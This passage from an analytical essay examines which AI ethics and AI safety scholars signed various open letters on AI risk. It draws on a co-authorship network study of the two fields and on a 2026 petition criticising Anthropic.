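| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Kate Crawford, Rachel Adams, Merve Hickok, Gry Hasselbalch, Urvashi Aneja, Alan Winfield |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Meredith Whittaker |

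Winfield signed both the pause letter and the Global Call, which name social harms as well as loss of control. His signature on the pause letter is certain even though the blog's copy is unreliable, because he explained it to the two MIT students who interviewed signers in 2023. He isn't on the early copy of the extinction statement's list of signers, and that statement names no social harms. One would expect a scholar with his concerns to choose this way, but his choices alone don't establish a pattern, and nobody knows whether the Center for AI Safety approached him.

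Organisations signed too. ALLAI, a Dutch group that promotes responsible AI, signed the Global Call, as did its president, Catelijne Muller. Connected by Data and Aneja's Digital Futures Lab also signed. The Center for AI and Digital Policy endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which Whittaker signed as an individual. An organisation's signature is harder to interpret than a person's, because it may reflect a vote of the whole staff or a quick decision by the director.

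### What a missing name means

A missing name doesn't show that a scholar refused. She may have meant to sign and forgotten, or her employer may have discouraged it.

None of the organisers has published who was asked to sign, so we can't tell what share of the invited ethics scholars agreed. Ten signatures could mean that all ten scholars invited signed, or that a hundred were invited and ninety declined or didn't reply. Organisers could clear this up without embarrassing anyone by publishing how many invitations they sent to each field.

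A missing signature is slightly stronger evidence that a scholar didn't want to sign when the letter was open to everyone. Anyone could sign the pause letter, and nearly anyone could sign the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Global Call's list was meant to be selective, but it includes a high-school student, a parish priest and a corporal in a French fire service, so an AI ethics professor who wanted to sign could almost certainly have done so without an invitation. Still, many professors never look for petitions to sign.

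Searching the lists for a name can give the wrong answer. Dori-Hacohen isn't among the first 50 names on the Center for AI Safety's page, so a reader who stopped there would wrongly conclude that she hadn't signed. The Global Call's list spells Muller's first name "Cateijne", so a search for the correct spelling finds nothing. The pause letter had forged signatures, so a name's presence on a list doesn't prove that the person signed.

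### Who works with whom

Organisers usually recruit their first signatories from people they know. If ethics and safety researchers rarely work together, an organiser from one field will know few people in the other. Ethics scholars could therefore be missing from a list even though none of them refused to sign.

Roytburg and Miller measured how often the fields work together. They searched 102,329 papers, published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or safety. They looked for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then used a language model to remove papers that had matched by accident. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the 9.5% that matched both as mixed.

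They then drew a network linking authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. In this network, 83.1% of links joined people in the same field. The two fields are similar in size, so the figure would have been about half if researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field. Safety researchers were a little more likely to write with others in their own field (73.5% of their links) than ethics researchers were (68.2%).

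The few connections between AI ethics and AI safety depend on a small number of people and papers. 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors out of 4,564, the share of links that stayed within one field rose to 89.7%. An organiser who wants signatures from both fields would therefore do well to start with these well-connected people.

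The headline figure probably makes the split look cleaner than it is. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed, meaning their work matched terms from both fields. But the three percentages are exactly consistent with every link joining two safety authors, two ethics authors, or one of each, with no third group. So the calculation seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each of them to one side. Either way, it provides little information about the half of these authors most likely to know people in both fields.

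The study also covers only conference papers, which leaves out much of the newest safety research. Matching words don't reveal anyone's opinions. For example, a computer scientist who removes gender bias from translation software counts as an ethics researcher but may not object to a letter about extinction.

Roytburg and Miller cite "broad support for the 2023 research moratorium" as evidence that both AI ethics and AI safety oppose unrestrained AI development. Winfield, Ruttkamp-Bloem and other ethics scholars signed, but Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", did not, so support was less broad among ethics scholars.

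Personal contacts can't explain those four refusals, but they are a more plausible explanation for the absence of people like Smuha and Crockett, who have no documented position on any of the four statements.

### A company as the common target

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned public share offering, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself has called dangerous, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders.

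Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence was among the first five signatories listed. Émile P. Torres, the philosopher and critic of longtermism, also signed, as did Simone Browne of the University of Texas, who wrote a well-known book on the surveillance of Black people, and Meetali Jain, whose organisation sues technology companies. Other signatories included Dan Hendrycks, Max Tegmark, David Krueger and Nate Soares, all of whom had signed the extinction statement.

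The text opens with "Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control". Signers need only accept that Anthropic has given this warning, which is easy to check, and needn't believe it. This wording allows Torres to sign as a critic of people who claim to be saving humanity, and Soares to sign because he thinks the company might help to kill everyone.

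A shared corporate target may unite people better than a shared danger, since this one united people who want very different things. Guillaume Verdon, who helped found a movement for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, signed alongside the founders of PauseAI. If Anthropic gave up its work on self-improving AI, Soares would want every other developer to do the same, whereas Verdon would presumably want them to carry on. The two men could not both have signed the extinction statement unless one of them changed his mind about the danger.

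There is less evidence that the target attracted more ethics scholars. Of the roughly 90 people named on the page on 18 November, at least 20 had also signed the extinction statement, and only a handful work mainly on harms that AI already causes. None of the panel of eight was among them. Chowdhury, Torres and Browne aren't on the Global Call's list or on the early copies of the pause and extinction lists, so the statement seems to have reached people the earlier appeals hadn't. But Crawford, Hickok, Hasselbalch, Aneja and Winfield signed the Global Call and were not among these first signers. Judging by these names, the company and the danger attracted different ethics scholars, and neither clearly attracted more.

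The comparison isn't a fair test, because AI became far more capable in the three and a half years between the pause letter and the statement on Anthropic. By then, some of the new signers might also have signed a text about the danger. Chowdhury, for example, had already taken part in the 2025 Singapore Consensus on safety research.

When a letter targets a company rather than a danger, its signers may include the company's competitors. Igor Babuschkin, another of the first five names, co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists Hendrycks as an adviser to xAI. These ties don't make the charges false, but they give some signers a possible commercial motive unrelated to either group's concerns, as with Elon Musk and the pause letter.

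The signatories also did not have to agree on a remedy, because the statement does not call for a law, a test or a halt to research. It calls on readers to "reject" the company's attempt to gain power. An investor could do this by not buying shares, and a job applicant could do it by working for a competitor.
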